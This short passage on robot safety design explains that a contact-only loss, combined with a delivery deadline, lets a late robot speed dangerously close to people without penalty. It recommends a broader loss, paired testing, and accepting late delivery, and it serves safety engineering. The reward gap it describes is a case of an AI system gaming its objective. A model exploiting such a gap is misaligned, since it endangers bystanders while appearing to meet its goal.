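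A deadline also makes gaps in the loss more dangerous. If the loss counts only contact, a late robot can pass ten centimetres from a child at full speed without any penalty. Testing a robot that stays parked would not reveal this gap. Before adding a deadline, the designer should include close passes, blocked exits and similar harms in the loss, then test the robot with and without the deadline in the same crowds. If the safety budget and the deadline still conflict on a trip, the robot should miss the deadline and report the delivery as late.
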